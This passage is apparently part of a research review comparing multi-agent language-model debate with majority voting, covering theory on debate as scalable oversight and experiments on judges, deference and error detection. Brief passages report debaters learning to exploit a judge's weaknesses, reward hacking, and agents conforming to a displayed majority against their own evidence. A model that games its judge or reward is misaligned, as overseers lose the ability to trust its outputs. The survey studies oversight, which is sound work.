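Suppose the question makes the correct concept twice as likely as a misconception. Two agents give wrong answers, each twice as likely under the misconception, and a third gives a correct solution that is eight times as likely under the correct concept. A vote would return the wrong answer, but the combined odds are 2 × 8 × ½ × ½ = 4 to 1 in favour of the correct concept, so a reader would probably side with the minority.

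A weak seed may not be enough, however. If the correct response were only 1.5 times as likely under the correct concept, the odds would be 0.75 to 1 and the misconception would win, even though all the assumptions still hold. Hu and colleagues' supporting theorem is that a set of responses containing a seed leads to higher accuracy in the next round than a set without one. As stated, this fails if the seed is weak and the other responses in its set are very misleading. With two concepts, it does hold if the sets differ only in the seed.

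The assumption about the question is also strong because it rules out the misconceptions that Estornell and Liu describe. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from different assumptions about the model's first reading of the question. The independence assumption is also hard to defend, at least after the opening round. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases, and copies of one model that have just read the same messages are likely to do both.

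Choi and colleagues' agents give every answer the same weight, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents give more weight to responses that fit the correct concept, so Hu and colleagues' result does not contradict the martingale result. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* calls the first regime "neutral" and the second "corrective", and proposes to debate only when a leading agent is uncertain. Let u be the share of uncertain questions, ρ the minimum probability that a consulted peer supplies a seed, and δ the minimum improvement when one does. The gain over the leader alone is at least u × ρ × δ. With u = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, this is three percentage points. The result assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them supplies a seed, which removes a large part of the damage term from Zhao and colleagues' identity. It also compares debate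 with a single answer, so a vote could still do better than debate.

Hu and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds, and debate scored higher than a vote of seven in 15 of 22 model-benchmark combinations, lower in six and the same in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of judging whether responses follow instructions, while a Llama model fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks. A debate could use up to 70 model calls, while the vote used seven. On one benchmark, the seven agents were usually either all right or all wrong by the second round, so agreement had reinforced wrong answers as well as right ones.

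### Is judging easier than answering?

We might expect q to exceed p because checking a solution can take less work than finding one. In the gems example, an agent that computed 140 rubies only has to notice that its peer used 40. But if the settling call uses the same weights as the samples, it may also make the mistake that led to a wrong answer. The answer to a factual question may have no steps to check.

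In a control experiment close to the smallest contest, Zhao and colleagues had a judge read the opening answers whenever four agents tied. Across four types of agent group and five benchmarks, this raised accuracy only from 76.1% with a fixed tie-breaking rule to 76.5%. Ties occurred on 8.8% of questions, so the judge was about four percentage points more accurate than the fixed rule on those questions. Adding two rounds of discussion before the same procedure raised accuracy to 78.3%, but used twelve agent calls instead of four. Discussion therefore improved accuracy beyond what the judge achieved alone, but this comparison doesn't show whether eight more votes would have helped as much.

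He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, asked when a system should overturn a majority. Three models from different companies debated each of 1,754 questions for two rounds and ended with a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The minority was right in 175 of these splits (25.5%). GPT-4o then read each full debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. It corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 that were right, lowering overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

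He and colleagues count the majority as right in the other 511 splits. By that count, GPT-4o chose correctly in 71.0% of splits, while always siding with the majority would have been correct in 74.5%. A judge that is right most of the time can therefore still lower accuracy. To help with three agents, it has to beat the majority's accuracy on disputed questions, which is higher than the accuracy of one more sample.

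He and colleagues did better with a more cautious method. They used questions with known answers to train a small classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as how much support each side's reasoning received and whether the minority had found an error. The classifier corrected 39 wrong majority answers and overturned nine correct ones, for a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the decision threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. With a single threshold for all datasets, the gain was 1.1 points.

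The benefits also varied by task. On GSM8K, the classifier recovered 11 of 16 correct minority answers and made no wrong reversals. On WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, it recovered one of 21. He et al. attribute the success in mathematics to clear signals, such as a minority agent pointing out an arithmetic error. This fits the idea that judging is easiest when individual steps can be checked.

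Stronger models may be better at using debate to recover a correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2 was the only language-model judge without a preassigned belief that became significantly more accurate after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and the open models became less accurate. A judge may be able to answer correctly without the debate, and reading the arguments can then make it less accurate.

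### When agents defer to each other

A settling call can have q below p even if the model is good at checking arguments, because it may follow a peer instead of checking. Suppose a careful reading would identify the correct answer 75% of the time, but the call adopts the more confident answer in 70% of cases and reads carefully only in the rest. If confidence is unrelated to which of two conflicting answers is right, then q = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, which is worse than a third voter with p = 0.6. If the more confident answer were right 70% of the time, q would be 0.715, and adopting it would do little harm.

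*Who Convinced Whom?* tested when agents change their minds by interrupting them after they had read their peers' messages but before they wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answers, 65.4% already chose the new answer at that point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered without seeing peers. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. When an agent changes its answer in a debate, much of the reasoning it writes may therefore justify a choice it has already made.

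A model processes an argument while reading it, so even an early choice may take the argument into account. Peers' reasoning generally influenced agents more than peers' answers alone, although the balance varied between models. But agents also responded to information about the source. A stated track record affected them more than professional credentials did, and the same text influenced them differently when the prompt attributed it to the agent itself. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents became more likely to accept a wrong answer when peers from their own group agreed on it, and less likely when the peers belonged to another group.

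Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer also matters. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding a small Qwen model's earlier answer raised the rate at which it gave in to a unanimous majority from 8% to 89%. In three of the four models tested, the internal activity of agents that had given in still represented the premise behind their original answer. An agent can therefore change its vote while still holding information that would have supported the old one.

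*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) is the clearest test of whether agents follow labels regardless of truth. Seven models from different providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, then saw each other's verdicts and short excerpts of reasoning. After one round, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% of cases, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When models changed their verdicts, they moved to the displayed majority 96.3% of the time.

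Shu then replaced the real verdicts with random ones, and 89.5% of the changes still followed the displayed majority. But deference explains only part of the new agreement, because asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any peers' verdicts produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Shu also had to drop about half of the cases because some responses were unreadable. The dropped cases were more contested, so the figures describe mostly easier ones.

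The judges disagreed less after discussion, which made their errors harder to correct. Shu replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. Before the discussion, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials, all involving the same two pieces of code. After one round of discussion, it changed no majorities, because a single vote can reverse only a four-to-three split and hardly any of those splits were left.

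## Can debate gain from computation when it adds no information?

An arithmetic problem already determines its answer, so an agent that corrects a peer's arithmetic can improve accuracy without adding any information in Shannon's sense. Measuring the benefit of such corrections requires a definition of information that accounts for the reader's limited computing power.

### What a limited reader can use

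Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition of information. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply, for example everything that a neural network of a certain size can compute. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average surprise that any of these rules achieves:

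H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) over all rules f in V

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that rule f gives to the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who sees nothing, and the usable information in X is the difference between the two:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller V, it differs from the "usable evidence" I(Z;Y|X), which assumes an ideal reader.

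Suppose a reader who can multiply but cannot search for factors has to say which numbers on a list are prime. Half of them are prime, and the rest are products of two primes. The reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each number, such as 391. If another agent finds the factors and writes "17 × 23", the reader can check the product and be certain that 391 is not prime. If the agent's search finds the factors of 80% of the composite numbers, a number for which it reports no factors is 83% likely to be prime. The reader is then left with an average of 0.39 bits of uncertainty per number, so the reports supply 0.61 bits of usable information. A reader with unlimited computing power would gain no information from the reports, because it could factor the numbers itself.

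The data processing inequality implies that computation that adds no information cannot help an ideal reader, who could have done the same processing alone. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, whose ciphertext and decryption carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. A reader who cannot break the code learns about those plans only from the decryption, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that processing makes existing information easier to use but does not create any. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality still holds for Shannon information and does not extend to the information a limited reader can use.

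Reading a peer's message does not always help. Usable information is never negative, but only because Xu and colleagues require that the reader can ignore X, and because their definition uses the best rule in V. A language model applies whatever rule it learned in training, and it may be unable to ignore a confident wrong answer. Voting also gains from extra computation, so debate needs some further advantage to be the better use of it.

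### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Debate may help because a later message can continue from an earlier one. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. Each token it writes becomes input for later ones, so a longer text allows a longer chain of dependent steps. If a problem needs ten steps and each answer has room for five, a hundred independent voters will all stop halfway, but an agent that reads the first five steps can do the other five. In the gems example, one agent continued from its peer's count of rubies.

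Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues prove in *Let Me Think!* (2025) that the difference can be very large. In their task, a model receives a shuffled list of links from a network made of two separate, identical pieces, along with a starting point and two possible destinations. It has to work out which destination is connected to the start. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can solve every such problem with one chain of reasoning whose length grows polynomially with the size of the network. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of a fixed length does barely better than random guessing.

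The proof relies on the unproven assumption that constant-depth circuits (the complexity class TC⁰) cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory (the class L). Writing a chain of fixed length and counting the votes of many such chains are both constant-depth computations, so the vote as a whole is subject to the same limit.

For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. In a network of two paths with 20 links each, a chain of 19 lookups always finds the answer, while a chain of nine or fewer is right exactly half the time. They also study networks with a series of junctions, where two routes, one twice as long as the other, connect each junction to the next. If the chains are somewhat too short, the number of votes needed for 67% accuracy grows exponentially with the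 number of junctions. They acknowledge that the lookup model is only a heuristic description of how language models reason.

Their experiments fit the theory. A small transformer trained to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved every test network at the deepest setting. One trained to write only the shortest route never produced a valid route at that depth. It could not compute the correct turns, so its chance of success was about that of guessing correctly at every junction, or 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for depth d. An even chance of getting at least one valid route would require about 33 samples at depth 3 and 532 at depth 5, and someone would still need a way to recognize the valid one.

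Larger models showed a similar pattern. Three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters needed chains of roughly a thousand tokens before their accuracy rose noticeably above chance, and extra votes helped little below that length. Once the chains were long enough, adding more of them improved accuracy with less computation than lengthening them. Long chains also require more computation per token, because each new token must attend to more earlier text.

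These results concern one long chain, and a debate provides only part of that length. Suppose a system writes six answers of 300 tokens each, or 1,800 tokens in total. In a majority vote, no chain of dependent steps is longer than 300 tokens. Two agents that revise at the same time for three rounds can build a chain of 900. Two agents that take turns can reach 1,800, but so can a single agent. Agents often rewrite the whole solution when they revise, and then much of the extra length repeats earlier steps.

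Another design adds one serial stage to a vote. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model first writes independent answers, then reads them all and deliberates. This consistently beat majority voting. With 16 answers per question, deliberation recovered the correct answer on many questions where fewer than half of the samples had given it. Where more than half were correct, the final answer was also correct over 98% of the time. Deliberation used model calls that the vote did not, but the result shows that a model reading the answers can do better than a majority vote without any exchange between agents.

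### One agent with the same budget

One copy of a model can in principle write whatever two copies write in turn, so debate also has to beat a single agent that thinks for longer.

Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In their debates, two agents answered each question and criticized each other's answers, then an aggregator gave the final answer, with all three sharing one limit on thinking tokens. Averaged over all models and questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single agent was right 41.8% of the time and debate 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.0%. Debate led only at 100 tokens, by 37.0% to 29.0%, when the limit was too low for either method to do useful reasoning.

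Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the average result. On the harder set of questions, its debate score was higher than its single-agent score at every token limit, with 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so part of debate's lead may come from the single agent stopping early. Under a limit of 1,000 tokens, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash showed fewer than 300 tokens of thinking on average when it worked alone, and about 500 when it worked as a chain of agents. Thinking tokens also exclude the text that agents read, so the comparison leaves out a major part of the computation that debate uses.

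*The Cost of Consensus* reports less clear-cut results. One agent received ten times the usual output limit and was told to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result. The table compares this agent with three rounds of debate on two sets of hard questions.

| Model and test | One answer | One agent, longer limit | Debate | Tokens used (longer limit / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
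| Qwen, mathematics | 25.6% | 43.5% | 58.8% | 630 / 18,240 |
| Ministral, mathematics | 24.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% | 1,543 / 23,816 |
| Llama, mathematics | 19.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 1,109 / 17,809 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 619 / 17,401 |
| Ministral, multiple choice | 53.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 1,536 / 28,631 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 46.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 1,408 / 18,723 |

The single agent won four of the six comparisons with less than a tenth of the tokens. *The Cost of Consensus* describes the single agent as comparable to debate or better for all models, but with Qwen, debate scored 15 points higher on mathematics. The single agents stopped long before they reached the longer limit, so the table does not show what one agent could have done with 18,000 tokens.

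A model with a higher limit may still use the extra room poorly. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains of thought for the same question. Choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5 to 19 points relative to a random choice, while on mathematics choosing the shortest usually raised it. Long chains may be more a symptom of failed reasoning than a cause, since a model keeps writing when its reasoning has gone wrong.

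Having agents refine their own answers has also produced mixed results. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), agents that did this performed worse than a single chain of thought, while debate beat majority voting by 1.3 points with comparable compute. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), however, refinement beat parallel voting at matched compute across several open models.

Nguyen and colleagues cut off a single agent's reasoning at different lengths. Accuracy was near zero below the length that a solution needs, rose steeply around it and then levelled off. A debater that uses part of a small context window to read the other agents' messages can have too little left for a solution, which puts it in the range where accuracy is near zero. In 47% of 980 settings, one agent did at least as well as the debating group, even though the group generated more text.

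If φ is the share of its best possible accuracy, p, that an agent reaches with the room it has, then reading peers can beat voting among the same number of agents only when

(gain in p from reading) × φ(room left after reading) > p × [φ(full room) − φ(room left after reading)]

If p = 0.8 and reading the peers' messages lowers φ from 0.95 to 0.85, the messages have to raise p by more than 9 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues measured this gain directly for four combinations of model and task and found that it was small, and in some cases negative.

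### When one agent stops being the better choice

Tran and Kiela also damaged the question's text to test their caveat about agents that use their context poorly. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random words or mask symbols, a chain of agents that each handled one step beat the single agent. The chain had no clear advantage when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the same trade-off for long tasks. A single agent makes more errors as its context fills up, while a series of fresh agents loses information each time one summarizes its work for the next. They measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that the series would do better from about 10 entries onwards. It did better at 20, 50 and 100 entries. But a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes gets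 the same benefit, so the gain comes from shorter contexts, and debate usually makes contexts longer.

Anchan and Sen also compare many short samples with one long one. As the budget grows, the error rate of a vote falls towards the share of cases in which the samples fail together, and the error rate of the long sample falls towards the rate that would remain after unlimited thinking. The method with the lower floor eventually wins. Suppose a short sample is wrong 20% of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%. If a common cause accounts for 30% of the samples' behaviour, voting levels off at 0.3 × 20% = 6% and wins, but at 50% it levels off at 10% and loses. This formula depends on a simple model of shared errors, and two sets of samples with the same correlation can have different floors.

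### Descending to one disputed step

Debate has a clearer theoretical advantage when someone has to judge an answer that is too hard to work out. Irving and colleagues describe the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, H can decide the problems in the class P. If one agent may supply a message x that H checks, the judge can decide problems in NP, such as whether a puzzle has a solution. If an opponent may then reply with y, the answer is "yes" when some x survives every possible y. With polynomially many turns, the condition becomes

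there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts

Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, has this form. One debater chooses the moves marked "there is", and the other chooses those marked "for every". If both play optimally, the winner's answer is correct.

A judge can settle a dispute about a long computation by checking one small part of it. For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes.

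| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4, 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 2, 13–16: 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 9–10: 1, 11–12: 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9: 1, 10: 0 | 9 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and then tests a single number. Since 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. A false total always leaves at least one false half, so she cannot avoid losing by splitting her count differently. A range of about a million numbers would take only 20 splits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends this result to any problem that such a debate can decide. The number of places in the transcript that the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

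A vote has no step like this. If three agents all mistake 9 for a prime, they answer seven and the vote returns seven, because voting amplifies their shared tendency without checking any step. In the debate, one opponent who finds the error is enough, however many agents agree with Alice. But if Bob had disputed the range from 1 to 8, where Alice's count was correct, she would have won with a false total. An opponent that is a copy of the same model may also believe that 9 is prime, in which case it would not dispute her count.

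The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they know the answer before the debate begins. If they reported it honestly, a single vote would be enough. The result therefore concerns a weak judge who has reason to distrust strong agents, and it doesn't show that two agents can solve a problem that neither can solve alone.

For problems with an exact mathematical definition, the judge needs only one agent. The theorem IP = PSPACE establishes that one untrusted agent can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem by responding to random challenges. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this method fails when the computation depends on something the judge can only query, such as human opinion or the web. Irving and colleagues' result still holds in that case because the debaters check each other. Chen and colleagues recover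 a one-agent method for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the queries return wrong answers, since the judge can then spot-check a few queries. Some computations depend on every query, and no efficient one-agent method exists for those.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In the original theorem, the honest side may need an exponential amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this weakness for problems that have a complete, checkable solution of polynomial length. In one version, Alice writes out the whole solution, Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however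 long the solution is.

Human judgments vary, so another version has Alice state probabilities. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, she might exclude a study by claiming that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her figure. If the conclusion is twice as sensitive to small errors in such figures, the judge needs to ask four times as many people.

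This only works if there is a full argument that a person could check in principle, and the debaters have to write it out. The halving method avoids this requirement because Alice only has to justify the part under dispute. But she can exploit the method by breaking an easy question into parts that nobody can check, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that no number in it is a factor. Bob knows that at least one assertion is wrong, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

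In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob give a probability for each assertion instead of looking for the false one. Alice earns points only by identifying a probability that is too high or too low. Here Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range in the same way, his error falls to about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. If the number of parts per claim and the required precision are fixed, this takes him a fixed multiple of her effort.

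That multiple grows quickly with the number of parts, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The method also requires a correct argument to be stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has ρ = 10. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the definition given here.

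An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels of division. With three levels, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, so training needs more precise estimates to tell honest from dishonest play. If a true claim has no stable argument, Bob can make the judge reject it by assigning low probabilities to its parts.

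## What changes when two debaters argue before a judge?

A debate can inform a judge who knows less than the debaters, even if neither debater learns anything from it. Suppose two copies of a model have read a story and the judge has not. Each copy already knows everything the other can quote, so neither gains evidence from the other's messages, but the judge may gain some from each genuine quotation. If Xⱼ is everything the judge has before the debate, the usable evidence is now I(Z;Y|Xⱼ), which is at most H(Y|Xⱼ). That limit can be high even when the debaters are certain of the answer.

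With a judge, the comparison with voting also depends on whether the voters are the informed debaters or judges who know as little as the one in the debate.

### Debaters with a story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this arrangement on science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge saw only their arguments. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

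| What the judge receives | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy: one expert argues for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

By Fano's inequality, a judge who starts with no idea which answer is right and ends up right 76% of the time must have received at least 0.2 bits of information from the debate.

Khan and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote among models that had read the story. When the judging model read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time, about 17 percentage points more often than after a debate. The debate also took a lot of computation, because a separate model chose each of its six arguments from 16 drafts. A vote among judges without the story would not have helped, since adding voters who are right 48% of the time does not make the majority more accurate. Debate is therefore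 useful here only if someone has a reason not to trust an informed model's answer.

The experiments used voting to combine verdicts on the same debate. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the judging model raised its accuracy by about four points. Pooling up to six human verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to 95–98%.

Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, but verified quotations may explain much of that advantage. The language-model judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone.

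*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a weaker advantage for truth in conversations between a person and a single model. When people started with little confidence, models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. Models were less persuasive when arguing for false claims only with people who were already confident of the truth. These conversations had no opposing debater, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

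### When the judge has the same information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* whether debate also helps a judge who is less capable rather than less informed. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and four models as judges. On the three tasks that hid an article from the judge, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all four judges did better still when they could read the article.

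On five text-only tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Debate significantly improved accuracy on these tasks only for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, was less accurate after a debate than when it answered directly. Such a judge has the same weights and information as the debaters, so debate can help only through extra computation. Khan and colleagues also found that, with GPT-4 in every role, debate scored below the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks.

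Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with the judge's direct answers, but not with a vote. A vote among the debating model's own answers would have been a natural comparison, since that model got 84% of the text-only questions right when it answered directly.

A judge can also fail to use evidence from the debate. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge's own faulty logic caused the mistake, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

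Later studies have not settled whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than guessing, while consultancy left them at about 50%. Weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy to 65.3%, but none of the methods for combining several language-model judges helped significantly.

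The same paper cites Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also describes two studies that trained models with debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also studies debate as a source of training signals and compares it with consultancy and with judging the answer alone.

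### Three ways to reward debaters

The debaters in these experiments had to persuade the judge, which does not necessarily give them a reason to be informative. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares this incentive with two others. In the paper's model, a question has two possible answers, 1 and 0. Alice believes the answer is 1, Bob believes it is 0, and the judge starts with their opening rationales, X₀.

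The judge weighs evidence by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more likely an observation is if the answer is 1 than if it is 0. Let Λ₀ be the judge's starting log-odds, including what the rationales contribute, and let l_A and l_B be the log-likelihood ratios of the two messages. The total after the debate is

Λ = Λ₀(X₀) + l_A + l_B

and the judge chooses 1 if this is positive. Suppose the rationales make 1 twice as likely as 0, Alice's message is three times as likely if the answer is 1, and Bob's is four times as likely if it is 0. The final odds are 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5 to 1, so the judge still chooses 1. A message that is equally likely under both answers adds zero.

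The sum is exact only if the messages are independent given the correct answer and the rationales, which is unlikely when debaters reply to each other. The results below hold without that assumption. They compare error rates with R(X₀), the lowest error rate an ideal judge could achieve from the opening rationales alone.

In competitive debate, each debater's reward is the probability that the judge picks its answer. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate the judge can guarantee is exactly R(X₀). The judge can guarantee this rate by ignoring the debate, but it can't guarantee a lower one. This is because there is always what economists call a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages have nothing to do with the truth and neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. This equilibrium exists because the reward depends on what the debaters say, not on whether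 it is true.

In consensus-seeking debate, the reward is for agreement, and the judge sees only the part of the messages M on which both debaters agree, written Φ(M). The second result is that

R(X₀,Φ(M)) ≥ R(X₀,M)

The judge makes strictly more errors if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have changed the decision. In the gems example, one copy might notice that the other used 40 rubies instead of 140 but drop the objection to reach agreement, so the judge would never see it. The paper's proof assumes that more bits always mean fewer errors, which is not true in general. The result still holds because Φ(M) is a garbling of M.

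In collaborative debate, each debater's reward is the evidence its message adds to what came before, I(Y;mᵢ|X₀, earlier messages), which is the per-step contribution with the opening rationales as the starting point. The third result is that the judge's error rate is then at most R(X₀). A message can change the judge's confidence without changing the verdict, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they add that the error rate is strictly lower whenever the messages carry any information.

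From these results, Chen and colleagues derive that collaborative debate has the lowest error rate, or ties for the lowest, and that competitive debate has the highest.

### How much depends on the choice of equilibrium

A game can have several equilibria. The definitions behind the ranking use the equilibrium with the most errors for competitive debate and the one with the fewest for consensus-seeking and collaborative debate.

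A two-town version of the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Alice remembers which bank of the river one town is on, and Bob remembers which bank the other is on. Each town is equally likely to be on either bank. Alice argues that the towns are on the same bank, and Bob argues that they are on opposite banks. Each names a bank at the same time, and the judge compares their reports.

If both debaters tell the truth, the judge is always right. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by lying. Neither knows which bank the other will name, so a lie is as likely to hurt as to help. It is also an equilibrium for both to name a bank at random, but then the judge is right only half the time.

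Collaborative debate has the same two equilibria in this example. One town's position alone reveals nothing about the answer, so a truthful report earns no more than a random one. Collaborative and competitive debate tie if we compare their best cases or their worst cases. Collaborative debate has the lower error rate, zero against 50%, only if we compare its best case with competitive debate's worst.

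Copies of one model, by contrast, usually know the same things. If they can also say anything regardless of the truth, no equilibrium of competitive debate helps an ideal judge. Once the judge has settled on a rule for reaching a verdict, the debaters face the same contest whether Alice's answer is right or wrong. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, Alice has the same chance of winning in every equilibrium of that contest. The verdict therefore cannot depend on whether her answer is right.

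Checks can break this pattern by making some messages impossible for a liar to send. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a quotation could be verified only if it appeared in the story. In Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result, the judge checks the final move directly, so a debater cannot defend a false claim with words alone. Current models may also not do everything they can to win. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer.

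### Finding errors with two different models

Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of debate on ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which a model decides whether another model's response contains an error. The main test used 420 GPT-4 responses on three tasks: writing math problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered.

In the collaborative method, two models first give separate verdicts, and the process stops if they agree. If they disagree, each model defends its verdict, looks for points the other has missed, and accepts the other's valid points. A judge then decides. The competitive version follows Kenton and colleagues and holds a debate on every response. The consensus-seeking version uses the revision debate designed by Du and colleagues.

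The main measure is an F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain errors) and recall (the share of errors that the method flags), with more weight on recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table shows scores averaged over three tasks and ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

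| Debaters | Better model alone | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points and consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points. It also beat the better model alone in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which paired GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Mistral model, it scored 1.5 points lower than GPT-4o mini alone.

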